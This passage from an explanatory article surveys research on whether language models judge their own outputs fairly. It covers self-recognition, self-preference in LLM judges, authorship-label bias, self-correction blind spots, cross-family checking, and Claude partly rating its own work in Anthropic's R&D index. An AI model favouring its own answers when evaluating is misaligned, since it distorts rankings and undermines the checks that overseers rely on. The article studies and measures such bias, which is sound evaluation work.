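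Swap tests also cast doubt on other kinds of self-report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment that asked models whether their temperature setting was high or low. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and another model that read the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgements about language in which the apparent advantage of a model reporting on itself came largely from similarity between models. If two models are alike, one can predict the other almost as well as the other predicts itself.

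Some evidence does support privileged access, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and each model predicted its behaviour better than another model trained on that same behaviour. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but note that the model may be working out what it would do and reporting the result, without examining its internal states. Ashuach and colleagues say the advantage was also often limited to simple tasks.

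## Does a model favour its own answers?

Even without special knowledge of its own answers, a model might judge them too kindly. This matters when developers use one model to rank the outputs of several, since a judge that favours its own outputs would distort the ranking. Three different effects can look like favouritism:

- Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own outputs above others of equal quality, even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author.
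- A label effect occurs when a judge gives a text a higher score because the prompt says that the judge wrote it, whether or not this is true.
- A self-correction blind spot occurs when a model leaves an error in its own turn of a conversation but corrects the same error in a user's message.

They also need different remedies. Removing authors' names prevents a label effect, but a judge could still prefer its own style. Starting a new conversation may help a model notice an error without making it fairer when it compares its answer with someone else's.

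### Recognising its own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then received its own summary alongside one by a person or another model. It had to choose the better summary under one prompt and identify its own under another.

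The researchers scored both answers by the probability that the model gave to its own summary. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Recognition was harder when the models saw one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. It rarely labelled any summary as its own, including those it had written.

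The study had no human ratings of which summaries were better, but the models' scores still revealed some self-preference. If two models agreed about quality, the scores they gave their own summaries would add up to 1, for example 0.6 and 0.4. For every pair, the total was above 1, so at least one of the two was favouring its own work.

To test whether self-preference is linked to self-recognition, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both reached over 90% accuracy. Across versions of the models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition.

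The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and they made three further checks:

- They considered whether fine-tuning had simply made the models' summaries better and therefore easier to recognise. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, which counts against this.
- They fine-tuned other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels in two summaries. These copies fell on the same line.
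- They told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary with their own label. On CNN/DailyMail, and for Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

The second check shows that the pattern doesn't depend on training for recognition, but it also suggests that something more general, such as order bias, may drive both scores. A model that nearly always picks the first option scores about 0.5 on both tests, so any training that makes it pay more attention to the summaries could move both scores together. The third check shows how models respond to a label, not whether they recognise a text without one.

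### Preferring familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is the kind it would write. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens, where the model gives the token at position t a probability pₜ, it is

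perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pₜ )

A text of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity because it produced them from these same probabilities.

The researchers first measured self-preference against human votes in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. Three judges had negative differences, meaning they tended to underrate their own replies. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained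 that it couldn't see physical objects before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

The gap of 0.520 may overstate the bias. People chose GPT-4's reply in about 88% of these comparisons, so the other 12% probably include many close calls, where even an impartial judge would often disagree with the voter.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared how often judges chose replies at different levels of perplexity. Most of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity replies, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the replies, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did, although the data contained no human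 votes on these models' own replies.

The familiarity explanation remains untested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexity couldn't be calculated. But familiarity could also account for the correlation that Panickssery and colleagues found. A model might choose the more familiar summary both when asked which is better and when asked which it wrote, so the two scores would rise together without one causing the other.

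### When a preference for oneself is justified

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because that answer is better. For summaries and conversation, a fair preference is hard to tell from a biased one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+).

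Eleven open models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, without being told who had written which. The researchers focused on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, and calculated two figures for each judge:

- The legitimate share is the percentage of its votes for itself in which its own answer was right.
- The harmful rate is how often it voted for itself when its own answer was wrong and the other was right.

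On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 96.6% but a harmful rate of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 such questions and votes for itself on all 95. If it also votes for itself on four of the other five, 96% of its votes for itself are justified, but it has voted for itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

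Models that solved more problems also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. But they also tended to have higher harmful rates on mathematics and multiple choice. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the models' confidence in their own mistakes. Having the judges reason before voting lowered the harmful rate, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates.

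### Separating favouritism from hard questions

A high harmful rate still doesn't prove favouritism. If a model can't solve a problem, it may also find a wrong solution convincing when somebody else wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing right answer stayed the same. Any extra preference for the judge's own wrong answer is then

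excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

They applied this check to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. For tasks without an answer key, other language models decided which reply was worse. The table gives some of the results, and its third column is derived from the other two.

| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Excess (points) |
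|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM summaries | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' difficulty with the questions. The remaining 10.4% may be favouritism. About half of the results lost statistical significance. In the summary task that had first suggested a link between self-preference and self-recognition, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for their own.

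But the reduction varied widely between judges. On mathematics, it averaged almost 99%, partly because several models had a negative excess. More than a third of Qwen2.5-72B's apparent bias remained, although the model had only 20 wrong answers to test. On multiple choice, seven of the 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own wrong answers, and the larger Qwen models were among those with the clearest remaining bias.

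The excess could arise without favouritism if another model's wrong answers were less plausible than the judge's own. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar. Familiar wording could still explain the excess, because the test doesn't match the two answers for perplexity.

The benefit of reasoning also became less certain with the new baseline. Reasoning before the vote reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

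### What an authorship label does

When two models write different texts, the effect of authorship on a judge is hard to separate from the effects of quality and style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models choose text instead of writing it. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 sentences. The models' choices differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

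All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on average, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others.

The researchers found an average self-preference of 0.181 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. Nearly all of it came from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores and so barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. Without these two judges, the average was 0.003 points.

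Individual judges can be biased even when the average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the size of the effect vary between them, they found no significant self-preference overall but large differences between judges. Some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The researchers matched selections that the judge had previously scored about equally, and gave both true and false labels to the judge's own selections and to those of other models. Selections labelled "own" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled "other" about 4.5. The real author made no significant difference to the score.

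All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges scored "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but the "other" scores more.

The result fits the "ownership bias" in earlier experiments, in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. It also suggests that a model can show this kind of bias without recognising its own writing, since a false label had the same effect as a true one. Developers can avoid the bias by not saying in the prompt who wrote the answer. This is harder in self-correction, where the prompt usually labels the draft as the model's own.

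The direction of the bias depends on the criterion. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The researchers didn't test tasks with right and wrong answers, where judgements depend less on taste.

### Missing an error in its own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models miss errors they can correct. He placed the same error in either the user's message or the beginning of the model's reply, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. In a simple example, the inserted error was 1 + 1 = 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

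He defined the size of the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers 80% of the time from a user's error and 28% of the time from the same error in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that hadn't been trained to reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4, a proprietary model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

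Most of the errors in the tests were not the models' own, and many were very easy to spot, so these figures don't show that moving an answer to the user's message would reveal 64.5% of a model's ordinary mistakes. When Tsui used mistakes that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, presenting them as a user's text helped the models catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of these corrections may have come simply from having a second attempt.

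The blind spot also doesn't show that a model favours its own answers. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" may treat its reply as finished, while a user's message always calls for a response. The experiment can't separate the effect of who appears to have written the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, so Tsui limits his claim to the roles in the conversation.

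His explanation is that ordinary training examples rarely show someone making a mistake and then correcting it. In several widely used training sets for chat models, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

Two experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training, so the models could already correct many of these errors but needed a cue to continue. Reasoning models often produce such a cue themselves. When they had to continue from an error, several of them most often began with a word like "wait".

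Another possible remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this, assuming that the model will then treat the work as somebody else's, but doesn't measure whether the blind spot disappears. Tsui's results with natural errors suggest that a new conversation alone may not expose many of them.

### Checking with a different model

Another option is to use a different model as the checker, since it may not share the first model's mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama), and answers from models in other families. It covered 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine tests of mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

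The researchers measured the gain by how much more accurate the approved answers were than all the answers together, much as Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap. This estimates how much accuracy would rise if the system kept generating new answers until the checker approved one. In trials with up to ten attempts, the measure predicted the actual improvement well.

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems didn't gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely than weaker models to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families.

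Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. These counts don't show how many of the checks were useful, but earlier checking could explain the small gain without any bias toward a model's own answers.

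The comparison also favours checking across families in some respects, because the averages for the three arrangements cover answers from different models. An accurate model has little to gain from checking itself, while a weaker model's answers leave more room for improvement and its mistakes may be easier to spot. A stricter test would keep the answers fixed and compare the model that wrote them with an equally capable checker from another family. Even so, Lu and colleagues found that gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, as one would expect if similar models miss the same mistakes.

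Developers should choose a capable checker from a different family from the model being checked. A weak model from another family may fail to recognise the first model's errors even if it doesn't share them.

### Anthropic's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and said that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any area it measured.

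Anthropic noted in its post on the index that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The index therefore partly involves a model assessing its own work or that of a closely related model, and the records may show which parts Claude did. The experiments with labels give a reason to check the ratings, but they don't show that the 26% is too high. Judging who led a task is different from judging how good the result is, and a label can also lower a score, as it did with the research proposals.

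A constant bias in the ratings would also have affected the February figure, so it couldn't easily explain the whole increase. It could still change the exact percentage, especially if many tasks fall near the boundary between Claude leading the work and collaborating on it.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could measure the bias directly by having people and other developers' models rate a sample of the records Anthropic rated, with Claude's name removed where possible, and comparing the results with Anthropic's ratings.
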